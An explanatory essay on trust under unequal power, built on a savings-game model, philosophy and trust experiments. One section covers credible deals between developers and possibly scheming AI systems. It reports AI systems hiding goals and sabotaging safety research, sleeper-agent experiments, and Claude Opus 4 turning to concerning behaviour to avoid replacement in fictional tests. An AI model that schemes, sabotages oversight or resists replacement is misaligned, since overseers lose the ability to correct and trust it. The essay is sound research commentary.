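Suppose Alice has new savings to invest every year. She comes back as long as the adviser is honest and leaves for good after a theft. If she leaves, the adviser can fill the time with other work that earns *w* thousand dollars a year.

The adviser also has to weigh future income against present income. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of income next year. If δ is 0.9, the adviser values 100 next year the same as 90 today, perhaps from impatience or because the arrangement has a one in ten chance of ending anyway.

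An honest adviser earns 25 every year, which is worth

25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25/(1 − δ).

A thief takes 150 this year and earns *w* in every later year, which is worth 150 + δ*w*/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

25/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + δ*w*/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 125/(150 − *w*).

The table's last column shows how many years the arrangement must last on average, including the current year, if the adviser is patient and worries only that the arrangement might end.

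| Adviser's yearly income without Alice (*w*) | Smallest δ that keeps the adviser honest | Average length needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.83 | 6 years |
| $10,000 | 0.89 | 9.3 years |
| $20,000 | 0.96 | 26 years |
| $25,000 | none below 1 | no length is enough |

Stealing brings the adviser an extra 125 now and costs 25 − *w* in each later year. When *w* is 20, the adviser loses only 5 a year, so the losses take 25 years to match the gain from stealing. When *w* is 25, losing Alice costs the adviser nothing, so stealing is profitable however patient the adviser is.

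Only income that replaces what the adviser earns from Alice counts towards *w*, so wealth alone doesn't make an adviser dangerous. An adviser with a thousand other clients and room for more still loses 25 a year if Alice leaves, the same as one with no other clients. Alice should therefore worry less about the size of the firm than about whether it has a waiting list from which it could replace her.

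Alice's own alternatives matter in the same way. Suppose the adviser has no other work, but Alice finds it hard to manage alone. After each theft, she comes back the next year with new savings with probability *r*, and otherwise leaves for good. The condition becomes δ ≥ 125/(150 − 25*r*). An 80% chance of her return raises the smallest δ to 0.96, as an outside income of $20,000 does. If she is certain to return, she can't credibly threaten to leave, so the adviser has no reason to be honest.

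The same formula applies when Alice owns a bank. If she can ruin an adviser who robs her, so that the adviser loses 100 a year afterwards, *w* is −100 and δ only needs to be 0.5.

A weak client can sometimes make honesty worthwhile for an adviser by accepting worse terms. Suppose *w* is 25. On the old terms, the adviser would earn nothing extra by being honest, so Alice has to fund the incentive from her own share. If she lets the adviser keep 40 of the yearly profit of 50, theft brings in only 110 more than honesty and costs the adviser 15 in each later year, so a δ of 0.88 is enough. But Alice then earns 10 a year instead of 25, and her trust threshold rises from 80% to 91% because she has less to gain.

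### Creatures too weak to resent us

David Hume considered an extreme case of this inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among us that could reason but was too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could have no rights or property against us, because we could command them without their agreement. Hume counted keeping promises among the rules of justice, so on his view a promise to such a creature would not strictly bind us.

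In the savings game, Hume's creatures are like clients who always come back and can't punish anyone. Hume thought they could depend only on our kindness, and his own example suggests that kindness may protect them very little. He wrote that their superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine they had this kind of power over them, and that the Europeans had abandoned humanity as well as justice.

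Someone who thinks a promise is binding however weak the other party is will reject Hume's conclusion about justice. But they can still accept that the weaker party has little evidence that the stronger one will keep its word. The savings game addresses only whether anyone should expect a promise to be kept, not whether it ought to be.

In Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest, trustees are often trustworthy because they want to keep the relationship going, but that wish is weak when the trustor is easy to replace. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that a trustee may also identify so closely with the trustor that they care about the trustor's welfare for its own sake. For example, small children can't punish or leave their parents, but most have good reason to trust them.

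Strangers rarely identify with each other so closely. Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust*, builds on the view that people judge others' trustworthiness by whether those others have an interest in behaving well. By this reasoning, a person dealing with a much stronger stranger will often find that the stranger has no such interest. Farrell also thinks that trust involves more than incentives, and that if institutions explained all good behaviour, it would be hard to talk meaningfully about trust.

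*Whom Can We Trust?*, edited by Cook, Margaret Levi and Russell Hardin, reports that new immigrants are often exploited by someone from their own country, on whom they depend and whom they at first believed trustworthy. Some newcomers misjudge the person. Others calculate that the likely return justifies the risk, and some have no choice because of conditions at home. In Alice's terms, the first group estimates *p* wrongly, the second estimates it to be above the threshold, and the third has a threshold near zero. An observer who saw all three accept the same job might wrongly conclude that they all trusted the employer.

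### When the balance is about to shift

A promise can also fail because the person making it will soon be stronger. Suppose Alice and the adviser own a business that will earn 100 a year for ten years. This year, Alice can still go to court and force a break-up, which would waste 10 a year and leave her with 60 and the adviser with 30. From next year, the adviser will control the accounts and can limit her to 20.

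Both would prefer to stay together, with Alice getting 65 a year and the adviser 35. The adviser can promise this, but from next year will have no selfish reason to pay more than 20. Even if the adviser gave Alice all of this year's 100, she would receive only 100 + 9 × 20 = 280 over the ten years, compared with 600 from a break-up. So she goes to court, and together they waste 100, even though neither has made a mistake or lacks any information.

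Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 1995, James Fearon listed it among the reasons rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. Robert Powell showed in 2004 that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the rising side can't compensate the declining side out of what they have to share now. If the adviser could later push Alice down only to 56, she would stay, because 100 + 9 × 56 is 604. She would also stay if the adviser could borrow 320 against future profits and pay her at once, because she wouldn't have to rely on the adviser's future goodwill to get that money.

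This problem is especially hard for governments. In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why rulers with harmful policies don't sell better ones to their citizens and take a share of the gains. He answered that no higher authority can enforce the deal. A ruler who stays in power can take the payment and then go back to the old policy. Giving up power first would remove that risk, but the ruler then couldn't make the citizens pay.

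### How the strong can bind themselves

An adviser who is free to steal may lose clients because of that freedom. The case in which *w* is 25 assumes a steady supply of new clients who haven't heard about Alice or have nowhere else to go. If 40% of them hear about the theft and stay away, *w* falls to 15 and the smallest δ falls to 0.93. If all of them do, *w* is 0 and the smallest δ is 0.83. Alice is therefore safer when the clients who could replace her would hear about a theft and stay away.

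The Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who did business over long distances, developed rules for dealing with one another that let them judge who among them would behave well. *Whom Can We Trust?* attributes the success of these arrangements to a shared written language and to the losses that followed a betrayal, which were likely to include status and friends as well as income.

Reputation protects a single client better than it protects all of them together. Suppose the adviser has 11 clients, each worth 25 a year, and all of them leave after any theft. Robbing Alice alone brings in 125 more than honesty but costs 275 in every later year, so a δ of 0.31 is enough to prevent it. Robbing all 11 at once brings in 1,650 instead of 275, and preventing that again requires a δ of 0.83. A long list of satisfied clients therefore shouldn't reassure Alice much if she suspects that the adviser plans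 to rob everyone at once.

The adviser can also hand over a hostage, meaning something valuable that the adviser will lose by cheating. Even if *w* is 25, a deposit of $125,000 makes theft no better for the adviser than honesty, provided that whoever holds it returns it only if the adviser is honest. The holder shouldn't be Alice, because she could keep the money by inventing a theft. A hostage that the adviser values but Alice has no use for would remove her temptation to lie.

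Most large deposits and contracts therefore need a third party, which in complex societies is usually the state. A state can enforce agreements between private people partly because it is stronger than they are, so Acemoglu's problem applies to the state too. One answer is to divide power. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders became more willing to trust the English Crown after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained control over its finances. The Crown could borrow more because it was less able to refuse repayment. *Whom Can We Trust?* favours institutions based on distrust of government, which give wary citizens enough information to monitor officials.

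A strong party may also keep its word out of principle. Cook describes David Messick and Roderick Kramer's view that people decide whether to trust someone by judging whether that person will follow ordinary ethical rules, such as honesty. An adviser with firm enough principles will be honest even when *w* is 25, but Alice has to find one. Cook also reports Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta's "secondary problem of trust", which is whether to trust the signs of trustworthiness. A dishonest adviser has more reason to imitate an honest one when there is more to steal.

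Great power does make a good record more informative. If an adviser could have robbed Alice with nothing to lose and hasn't, fear can't explain the adviser's restraint, though the adviser may be waiting for her savings to grow.

### What a developer's promise is worth to an AI system

The developer of an AI system has power over it both as a trustor and as a trustee. As a trustor, it can test the system, retrain it or shut it down, although none of these methods guarantees good behaviour. As a trustee, it can break a promise to the system more easily than the adviser can break one to Alice, who can notice a theft, remember it and leave. An AI system may keep no memory of a conversation, can't take its work to another company, and learns about the world largely from material its developer selected.

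Some researchers nevertheless want developers to be able to make believable promises. They worry that an AI system may hide goals its developer did not intend. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying such a system to reveal itself, stop sabotaging safety research or help make later systems safer. Their proposal is aimed at systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking control and can expect more capable successors to replace them.

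According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, such deals require, at minimum, that the system behaves better when people offer deals and that its behaviour depends on whether they seem likely to follow through. The deals need not assume that the system is conscious.

Suppose a system that reveals itself to a developer would lose 100, measured by its own goals, if the developer broke its promise to pay, and would gain 25 overall if the developer kept it. These are the same stakes as Alice's, so the system should accept only if the chance of payment is at least 80%. Developers routinely test systems with invented situations. If a developer stages nine fake offers for every genuine one and the system can't tell them apart, the chance of payment is only 10%, even if the developer honours every genuine offer. For the chance to reach 80%, the developer can stage at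 most one fake offer for every four genuine ones.

The developer could offer more, and with a gain of 900, a 10% chance would be enough. But Stastny and colleagues point out that an implausibly high offer may be less credible.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies to make a developer's promises more reliable. The first is to stop faking deals. Researchers could still deceive AI systems in most experiments, but not about payment for evidence of misalignment or in other situations where both sides would benefit from honest negotiation.

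The second policy is an "honesty string", a piece of text that the developer promises never to put beside a lie, except in the general text used for early training. The developer would normally remove the string from users' messages so outsiders couldn't misuse it. Finnveden considers replacing it with a cryptographic key, but knows of no way for a language model to check one without external tools. The developer could tamper with those tools, so the model would still have to rely on the developer.

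The third policy is that the developer would later try to compensate a system that harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if it did so because somebody deceived it. This would give the system a reason to accept even an offer that might be fake. The developer would have to keep the system's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and enough records to work out what it was owed. Finnveden accepts that compensation would need a limit, because a company couldn't fully compensate a system for giving up an 80% chance of controlling the world.

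These policies would restrict some safety tests. Developers sometimes need to know how a system responds to any plausible message, including a false promise accompanied by the honesty string. Finnveden would allow this if the system knew to expect such lies. For each version of a system, a company would then have to choose between testing it with every kind of plausible message and being able to make credible promises to it.

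Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (May 2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. It reserves a pair of tags for honest statements. A compliance officer would review every known use of the tags and report publicly each quarter, and the company would protect whistleblowers. The company would also promise not to remove examples of its own violations from the training data. The draft states only an intention on compensation, because Forethought has not worked out the details.

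However, the company would employ the compliance officer and choose the data from which the system learned about the officer's reports. Both Finnveden and Forethought hope that a capable system could recognise years of genuine public discussion, which would be hard to fabricate. This is plausible, but the promise's credibility would then depend on how well the system can detect forgery. Developers also have reasons to produce convincing false material for other tests, and getting better at this would weaken the evidence for their real promises.

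Past experiments have set mixed precedents. Finnveden objects to one on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide harmful behaviour, because the researchers offered the model something very like a deal and did not follow through even when it confessed. He thinks an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt set a better example. The researchers offered a version of Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment, and they kept their main commitments. The prompt still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model, though Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the situation when Claude asked for more information.

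### Trustees, courts and early payment

Stastny and colleagues also propose that the developer donate to a third party, a foundation whose trustees would use the money to further the interests of the system that made the deal, within the law and without endangering humanity. The foundation would probably keep most of the money in escrow until people could judge whether the system had kept its side. The trustees could make contracts, which the system can't do because it is not a legal person. The system would then need to trust the foundation more than the developer, but it would still have to believe that the foundation existed.

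Legal rights would bind the developer more directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to hold property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits. Without such rights, they argue, humans and AI systems may each see an advantage in disempowering the other first. Enforceable contracts would let them make many small exchanges, giving each side something to lose by attacking. The same logic applies in the repeated savings game, but here a court would make the early rounds safer.

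In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) looks for a scheme that doesn't depend on AI systems suing people. Nardo suggests that AI systems might doubt that human courts would enforce judgments against humans when it mattered most. This is Hume's problem on the scale of a society, since humans would write the laws, staff the courts and be able to repeal the AI systems' rights. The doubt seems strongest for large claims. If a court regularly upheld small contracts, AI systems might still believe it would uphold the next small one, because many people would have come to rely on the court.

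The timing of payment matters when power shifts. A system that reveals a hidden goal has given up the main thing it had to offer, and by default it forgets the negotiation while the developer keeps the information. If payment comes years later, the system has to trust people it no longer has any leverage over, and the developer may not be able to make promises on their behalf. The taxonomy of barriers notes that nobody alive today has the authority to commit the resources of the far future, and recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a developer could pay at once for evidence of misalignment that researchers can check immediately.

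The developer also has reason to doubt the system. A promise not to seize power is hard to verify, and if AI systems become much stronger than people, it may have to hold after humans can no longer enforce it. Stastny and colleagues suggest that delaying payment could make the system's promise easier to believe, because it gives the system a stake in a future that humans still control. But the delay also makes the developer's promise to pay harder to believe. Paying part at once and holding the rest in escrow is a reasonable compromise, though it doesn't remove either problem.

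### What Anthropic has promised its models

Anthropic, for example, made promises of this kind in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. One motive was safety, because in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of avoiding replacement but resorted to concerning behaviour when it had no other option.

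In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Anthropic called keeping the weights a small, low-cost first step. Because the cost is low, the company would gain little by breaking the promise, which makes it easy to believe. For the same reason, keeping it is little evidence of whether the company would keep an expensive promise.

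Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to paying users. The model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter in which to publish weekly essays for at least three months. This went further than the original commitments required, though Anthropic declined to promise the same for every later model. The company also acknowledged that a model's answers in an interview may depend on how much it trusts the company and believes the interview is real.

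Anthropic makes broader promises in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its models. It says it will explain its reasoning to Claude, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust increases. Anthropic recognises "important asymmetries of information" and of power between itself and Claude, and hopes to find ways to help Claude trust the company when it matters. But it says it cannot promise Claude a future in which people treat AI systems with appropriate care.

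The constitution repeats the promise to keep model weights, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still carried the commitment in August 2026. The broader promises are less secure, because the company can revise the document that contains them. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the constitution, expect it to change in important ways. Claude can't vote on those changes or challenge them in court, so it depends mainly on the company's principles and on outside observers. Customers can see whether Opus 3 is still available, but they can't easily check whether a company has kept weights that nobody uses.

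Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that developers must not train them to act as though they have rights. He fears that a system which believes it is entitled to welfare and freedoms may be impossible to control. Even if he is right about consciousness, the case for making deals with AI systems largely stands, because it depends on how they behave. His concern about control is harder to answer. Making a developer's promise more credible requires giving someone the means to enforce it. If the AI system gets those means, the developer loses some of the power that reduced its need to trust the system.

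## How people with more and less power actually trust

Many people with little power trust those with more, although they ought to be the most suspicious if promises from the strong are hard to believe. Patients, for example, let surgeons they have just met operate on them while they are unconscious. These people may be making a mistake, or theories of trust may be based on the wrong examples.

In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier argued that modern moral philosophers had focused on the wrong examples, contracts between adults of roughly equal power. She blamed this partly on the fact that most of the philosophers were men who had few adult dealings with women. A contract is an odd model for trust because it is meant to leave as little as possible to the other side's discretion.

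Baier started from infants instead. A baby can't choose its parents, check their record or offer them anything in exchange, but it still takes food from them. Parents don't have to win this trust, though they can destroy it. Baier treats the wary trust between two merchants signing a contract as a special case that comes later in life, with much of human trust falling between the merchants' and the baby's. Alice, who calculates odds and can leave her money in the bank, is much closer to the merchants.

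In her Princeton lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) argued that other people's power to help us can't be separated from their power to harm us. A nurse who has the drugs to relieve pain also has enough to kill. When we trust people, we let them decide how best to look after us, and we wait a while before asking for an account. On this view, we can't trust people without giving them some power over us.

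Baier illustrates this with a story by John Updike. A father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, misses the catch and has to pull him out. The boy's mother slaps the father. The boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, though she was the one he could count on to defend him. Baier finds this quite understandable, because the father had meant well and made a mistake, whereas the mother's anger had seemed aimed at the boy too. Someone judging which parent would keep the boy safe might well choose the mother, but the boy cared more about goodwill.

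### When trust protects an unfair arrangement

Baier didn't think trust between unequals was always good. She pointed to the history of marriage, in which husbands and wives could trust each other, and deserve that trust, while the arrangement exploited the wives. A firm can likewise underpay its workers while keeping a cosy family atmosphere. She warned that such exploitation may go "unnoticed for long periods because it is bland and friendly".

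Suppose Alice's adviser never steals but quietly keeps $20,000 of her $25,000 share of the profit as fees. She would notice a theft but doesn't notice the fees. She now stands to gain only $5,000 and could still lose $100,000, so her trust threshold is about 95%, though she thinks it is 80%. If nine advisers in ten are honest about her savings, she believes she gains $12,500 on average when she actually loses $5,500. Her trust keeps her in a deal she would refuse if she knew the terms.

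In the 1986 essay, Baier proposed a test for whether trust of this sort is morally sound. Each party relies on something in the other, such as affection, fear or ignorance. The relationship is sound to the extent that it would survive if both found out what the other was relying on. Alice's arrangement fails because the adviser counts on her not reading the fees. A marriage would also fail if the wife depended on her husband's fear of her spies, or if the husband depended on hiding his affairs. A parent and a small child can pass despite their very unequal power, because the parent's love for the child doesn't depend on secrecy.

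Baier's test is demanding in some ways and lenient in others. People raised to believe they deserve less could pass it, since they may learn exactly why the other side is content and carry on as before. A criminal gang could also pass. Her lectures partly deal with the gang, because she says the first thing to check is what the trust is for, and gives the example of a death squad whose members trust one another with good reason. The test doesn't seem to deal with people who have accepted an unfair share.

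*General Exploitation Theory* treats dependence as one of several conditions that make a person easier to exploit, because a dependent person finds it harder to resist or leave. Dependence alone isn't exploitation, since the stronger party still has to use the opportunity.

### Four experiments on power and trust

Baier's argument shows that trust and inequality can exist together, but not how often they do. Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015) introduces the question with the example of a single mother who needs a flat. A wealthy landlord offers her the perfect one, but he asks for a deposit and invites her to move in before he has drawn up the lease. She has to decide whether to write the cheque.

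Theories that treat people as rational actors predict that a mother will trust her landlord less than he trusts her, because he can easily replace her. The rival theory, motivated cognition, holds that people tend to reach the conclusions they want. On this theory, the mother badly wants her landlord to be decent, because the alternative is too uncomfortable to think about, so she comes to believe that he is.

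In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015) tested these predictions against each other in four experiments. Reimann and Schilke (2015) described the set-ups for general readers in *How Power Affects Our Faith in Others*.

In the first experiment, participants negotiated the sale of a batch of mobile phones. The researchers gave some participants a good fallback (another buyer) in case the talks failed, and gave others a poor one. Participants then filled in a survey about how much they trusted the other negotiator. Those with the good fallback reported significantly less trust.

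The second used an investment game like Fehr and Rockenbach's, but without fines. The researchers let some participants switch partners, and these more powerful players sent significantly less.

In the third and fourth experiments, participants imagined being typists with a possible new client. They could type a free sample and hope the client came back with paid work, or save their time. The researchers varied how urgently the typist needed business and how much the client depended on the typist. In both experiments, typists with more power were significantly less trusting.

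The weaker party trusted more every time, the opposite of the rational prediction. The fourth experiment also tested why. According to Eller College of Management, a stronger belief in the client's benevolence explained the weaker participants' extra trust, and the researchers found no significant effect for beliefs about the client's ability or integrity. Schilke and colleagues trace this to hope. Having little power made people more hopeful about the client, so they saw the client as kinder and trusted the client more.

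The evidence that hope explains the overall effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers assigned power at random, but they measured hope and belief in benevolence without manipulating either. People who had already decided to type the sample might have reported more hope to make sense of their decision.

Stanford University's *The less powerful are more generous with trust than the powerful* quotes the researchers' suggestion that less powerful people's "irrational" trust helps to explain why very unequal societies last. If people with little power refused to trust those above them, a hierarchy would be much less coordinated and stable. Baier would probably accept this and find it worrying, since such trust would also sustain unjust hierarchies.

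### Trusting more or needing trust more

The results could also occur if weak and strong participants had the same opinion of their partners. In *Durable power and generalized trust in everyday social exchange*, a letter to the journal that had published the experiments, Wu and Wilkes (2016) objected that participants with power have better alternatives and so "do not need to trust their exchange partners".

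Suppose a free sample costs a typist $20 of time. If the client comes back, a typist with plenty of other work ends up $20 better off, and one with no other work ends up $80 better off. By the usual formula, the busy typist should offer the sample only if the chance that the client returns is at least 50%, and the other typist only if it is at least 20%. If both think the chance is 35%, only the typist who needs the work will type the sample. An experimenter who counted samples would report that the weaker typist was more trusting, though both typists believe the client is equally likely to return.

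This objection is strong against the investment game and the decision to type a sample, because both measure what people did. It is weaker against the negotiation experiment, in which people reported their trust directly, and against the benevolence scores. A seller with a better fallback has less reason to do the deal, but no obvious reason to think worse of the buyer.

Wu and Wilkes also wrote about durable power, which people hold for years, and generalised trust, which is trust in people in general. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016) replied in *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*, which extends their claim to durable power and generalised trust.

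*The Relationship Between Social Class and Generalized Trust* (Qiang, Li and Han, 2021) describes the link between higher social class and greater trust in people generally as well documented. The study tested, with 480 adults in China, whether the link arises because people of higher class feel more in control of their lives. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology adds that people of low socioeconomic status are likely to see the powerful as malevolent and untrustworthy. But class involves far more than power over a particular person. A rich person can also afford to lose a deposit, and may have lived among people who had good reason to treat them well.

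Poorer people may say they trust others less, yet take more risks on them. The paper *Lower social status predicts greater behavioral trust in social exchanges* connects lower status with more trusting behaviour, and predicted that a lower sense of power would explain the link. The gap between what people say and what they do would make sense if people with fewer alternatives often take chances on those they doubt. Social distance could also matter. According to Stanford University, the researchers suggest that people may distrust politicians in Washington but trust local ones they deal with in person.

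### Unequal pairs compared with equals

All four of the 2015 experiments compared people with more power to people with less. If the weaker group trusts more, the weak may be unusually trusting or the strong unusually distrustful, and only a control group with equal power can show which. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on power and found that many studies lack such a group. Without one, researchers tend to attribute any difference to high power.

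Du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Relative power and interpersonal trust* that people on both sides of an unequal relationship trusted each other less than equals did. They ran eight main studies and 16 supplementary ones, with 10,531 participants in all. Their explanation is that inequality makes people more aware of a conflict of interest. A supervisor may suspect that subordinates want to do less work, while the subordinates may suspect that the supervisor wants more work for the same pay. The effect was weaker when the pair belonged to a group competing against another group, which gave them a common interest.

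In one supplementary study, participants took the role of a supervisor, a subordinate or a peer and played a trust game with someone they believed to be another participant. Supervisors and subordinates both trusted less than peers did. In other supplementary studies, participants thought of a real colleague with more, less or the same power. Subordinates fairly consistently trusted less than equals did, but the gap between people with high power and equals was sometimes too small to be statistically significant.

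In another of the studies, researchers told some participants to expect further dealings with the other person and told the rest not to. Inequality reduced trust about equally in both groups. This result fits poorly with the repeated savings game, in which an adviser's good behaviour depends entirely on what they stand to lose later. When people answer a questionnaire, they may not consider what the other person stands to lose.

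Du Plessis and colleagues also tried to repeat the investment game in which some players could switch partners. According to the supplement to *Relative Power and Interpersonal Trust*, they found no significant difference between players with high, low and equal power, and the gap between high and low went slightly the other way. But each group had only about 50 people, which gives an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations and means it will often miss anything smaller. The researchers also say that their version may have felt less realistic than the original, or that Wu and Wilkes may be right that switching changes how much people need to trust.

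The failed replication weakens the case that powerlessness makes people trusting, and the much larger set of studies that included a group with equal power weakens it further. But the two research programmes mostly tested different situations. The typists knew almost nothing about the stranger they faced, so they could easily hope that the stranger was trustworthy. People asked to think about their own boss have years of evidence about how that boss behaves, and perhaps some grievances.

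The type of power differed too. A seller who has another buyer can leave, whereas a supervisor can give orders. Someone who depends on another person for business may have more to hope for than someone who has to take orders.

### Losing power, gaining power and being respected

In three experiments and a field study published in 2019, psychologists found that people in powerful but unstable positions trusted others less because they worried about losing their power. A manager who expects a reorganisation, for example, may start to see an ambitious deputy as a rival. This distrust can be rational, because it is hard to rely on promises from someone who is about to become stronger.

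Whether someone is gaining or losing power can matter as much to trust as how much power they have. In *Dynamic influences of power on trust*, Brion, Mo and Lount (2019) found that gains in power went with greater trust in others, partly because people's views of others' trustworthiness also changed. A newly promoted manager may therefore trust colleagues more than before, even if equals in secure positions would trust one another even more.

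Trust also depends on how the powerful person behaves first. In *Power Dynamics and the Reciprocation of Trust and Distrust*, Mooijman (2023) reports five preregistered experiments, whose plans he recorded before collecting the data. People were more likely to return both trust and distrust when it came from someone powerful, because they believed that powerful people act more on their own dispositions than on circumstances. An employee takes it as a compliment when a boss hands over the keys to the safe, but a boss may reasonably conclude that an employee who relies on the boss had little choice.

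Status often goes with power, but the two affect trust differently. Power is control over things other people value, while status is the respect others grant. A retired judge may have a great deal of status and almost no power, and a parking inspector the reverse. In 2012, Robert Lount and Nathan Pettit found that having status makes people trust others more. Respected people have some reason to expect good intentions, since others usually treat them well. Control over resources doesn't give people the same reason, because others may be pleasant to them only to get something.

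People also trust high-status people more. *Distrust as a form of inequality* (Kubota, Venezia and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants decided how much to invest in strangers. In the first, participants learned each partner's socioeconomic status and invested more in high-status partners. In the second, only the partners' clothes conveyed status. Clothes that earlier raters had judged expensive made no significant difference, but participants invested more in partners they later rated as high in status. In the third, larger experiment, participants showed about 14% more trust in partners they rated higher in status, and about 10% more in partners wearing more expensive clothes.

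Another set of four experiments applied this to promises, using a similar investment game in which some partners promised to return at least half of the multiplied sum. Investors gave more money to partners who made this promise if those partners had high status, whether from a mathematics test or from their university. The investors may have expected them to be more honest. In the savings game, by contrast, a high test score or a famous university doesn't change what an adviser gains by stealing.

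These results concern different things, and only some of them concern the trust people feel.

| Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Weaker negotiators reported more trust, and weaker typists thought the client kinder (Schilke and colleagues) | trust people feel |
| Weaker players sent more money and weaker typists gave more free samples (Schilke and colleagues) | willingness to cooperate, which mixes felt trust with need |
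| People with good alternatives needn't rely on a partner (Wu and Wilkes) | need for trust |
| Both sides of an unequal pair trust less than equals (Du Plessis and colleagues) | mainly trust people feel |
| Insecure power lowers trust | trust people feel |
| Investors send more to high-status partners (Kubota and colleagues) | willingness to cooperate, based on a judgement of the partner |

These findings do not show whether the trust was deserved. The typists with less power thought better of the client, but the client was imaginary, so nobody could check whether powerful clients return less often. The rational prediction is that the powerful behave worse and that the weak expect them to, and the 2015 experiments tested only the second claim. Powerful people could be as unreliable as the theory implies, in which case the weaker party's hope would be a harmful mistake.

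### Trusting when there is no choice

The participants in these experiments could all choose to keep their money or time, unlike a tenant with nowhere else to go. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the tenant's position trusts at all.

*A Free Choice to Trust* examines this question through everyday cases such as getting on a bus or paying in a cheque. Onora O'Neill has suggested that people often have no choice but to trust in such routine matters. Philip Pettit makes the more guarded claim that they may have no option but to make trust manifest, that is, to act as though they trusted.

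People can rely on someone they don't trust. Suppose two patients need operations and only one surgeon is within reach. One patient believes the surgeon will take care, and would feel betrayed to learn otherwise. The other thinks the surgeon is careless and asks a relative to watch over the treatment. Both rely on the surgeon because they have no alternative, but only the first has the attitude that Baier calls trust.

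If trust is a decision, as Gambetta defines it, then neither patient trusts, and neither does Baier's infant. Extreme inequality then eliminates trust by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If trust is an attitude, people with no choice can still trust a great deal. The second view seems better because it preserves an obvious difference between the two patients. But its defenders have to explain what attitude a newborn could have, and perhaps they can say only that trust begins with a baby's confidence.

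Pettit has also argued that showing trust can make people more trustworthy, because most people want to keep the good opinion of others. This works badly for someone who has no other choice. The landlord knows that the tenant had to take the flat, so taking it didn't show trust. To show trust, the tenant would have to do something optional, such as paying rent early, which would make the tenant more vulnerable.

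Hope can cost people money if they have a poor alternative, but not if they have none. Suppose declining costs Alice $50,000, so she should hand over her savings only if the chance that her adviser is honest is above 40%. The evidence suggests that only 30% of advisers are honest, so she should decline, because handing over her savings would cost her $62,500 on average. If hope raises her estimate to 50%, she hands them over and is $12,500 worse off on average than if she had declined. If declining would cost her the full $100,000, hope doesn't change her decision and may let her sleep better. But it could also stop her looking for another adviser, which would keep her dependent on this one.

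## What complete information settles and what it leaves open

Alice could try to find out whether her adviser is honest instead of just hoping so. Simmel thought that people who knew everything about someone would have no need to trust them, but people usually learn one thing at a time. Alice could learn about the adviser's record, payoffs, disposition, chosen action or decision rule, and some of these would help her much more than others.

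| What Alice learns about | Example | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Record | no client has reported a theft in ten years | whether the adviser was ever free to steal |
| Payoffs | honesty brings $25,000 and theft $150,000 | how much the adviser cares about anything besides money |
| Disposition | the adviser hates letting people down | whether that feeling outweighs an extra $125,000 |
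| Chosen action | the adviser has decided to be honest this year | what the adviser will do next year |
| Decision rule | the adviser robs only clients who never read their statements | whether the adviser thinks she reads hers |

A record covers only what somebody has noticed. Bhaskar and Thomas, who study how rating systems can encourage cooperation in large societies, mention a builder whose shoddy work may go undetected for a while. The builder's latest customers may be satisfied only because rain hasn't yet exposed the defects.

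In game theory, a payoff includes everything a player cares about, so payoffs and dispositions overlap. If guilt would feel as bad to the adviser as losing $130,000, theft is worth only $20,000, and the adviser prefers honesty. But Alice can find out what the adviser stands to gain more easily than how guilty the adviser would feel, so it helps to consider money and character separately.

Alice learns most from knowing the adviser's decision rule, because it specifies what the adviser will do in every situation. People can't read each other's decision rules in full, though some computer programs can.

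In game theory, players have complete information when they all know one another's options and payoffs, and know that the others know them too. This definition doesn't include knowing what anyone will do.

### When everyone knows the payoffs

Suppose Alice and a friend each decide whether to invest in a joint business, without knowing what the other has decided. Each gains $25,000 if both invest. Someone who invests alone loses $100,000, and someone who stays out gets nothing. Neither could gain by letting the other down, and both know it. But because Alice could lose four times as much as she could gain, she still needs to be 80% sure that her friend will invest, as she did with the adviser. If each suspects that the other will lose their nerve, both stay out.

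Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) describe a similar case in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Even when two players are certain that both would enjoy cooperating, they cooperate only if each expects the other to.

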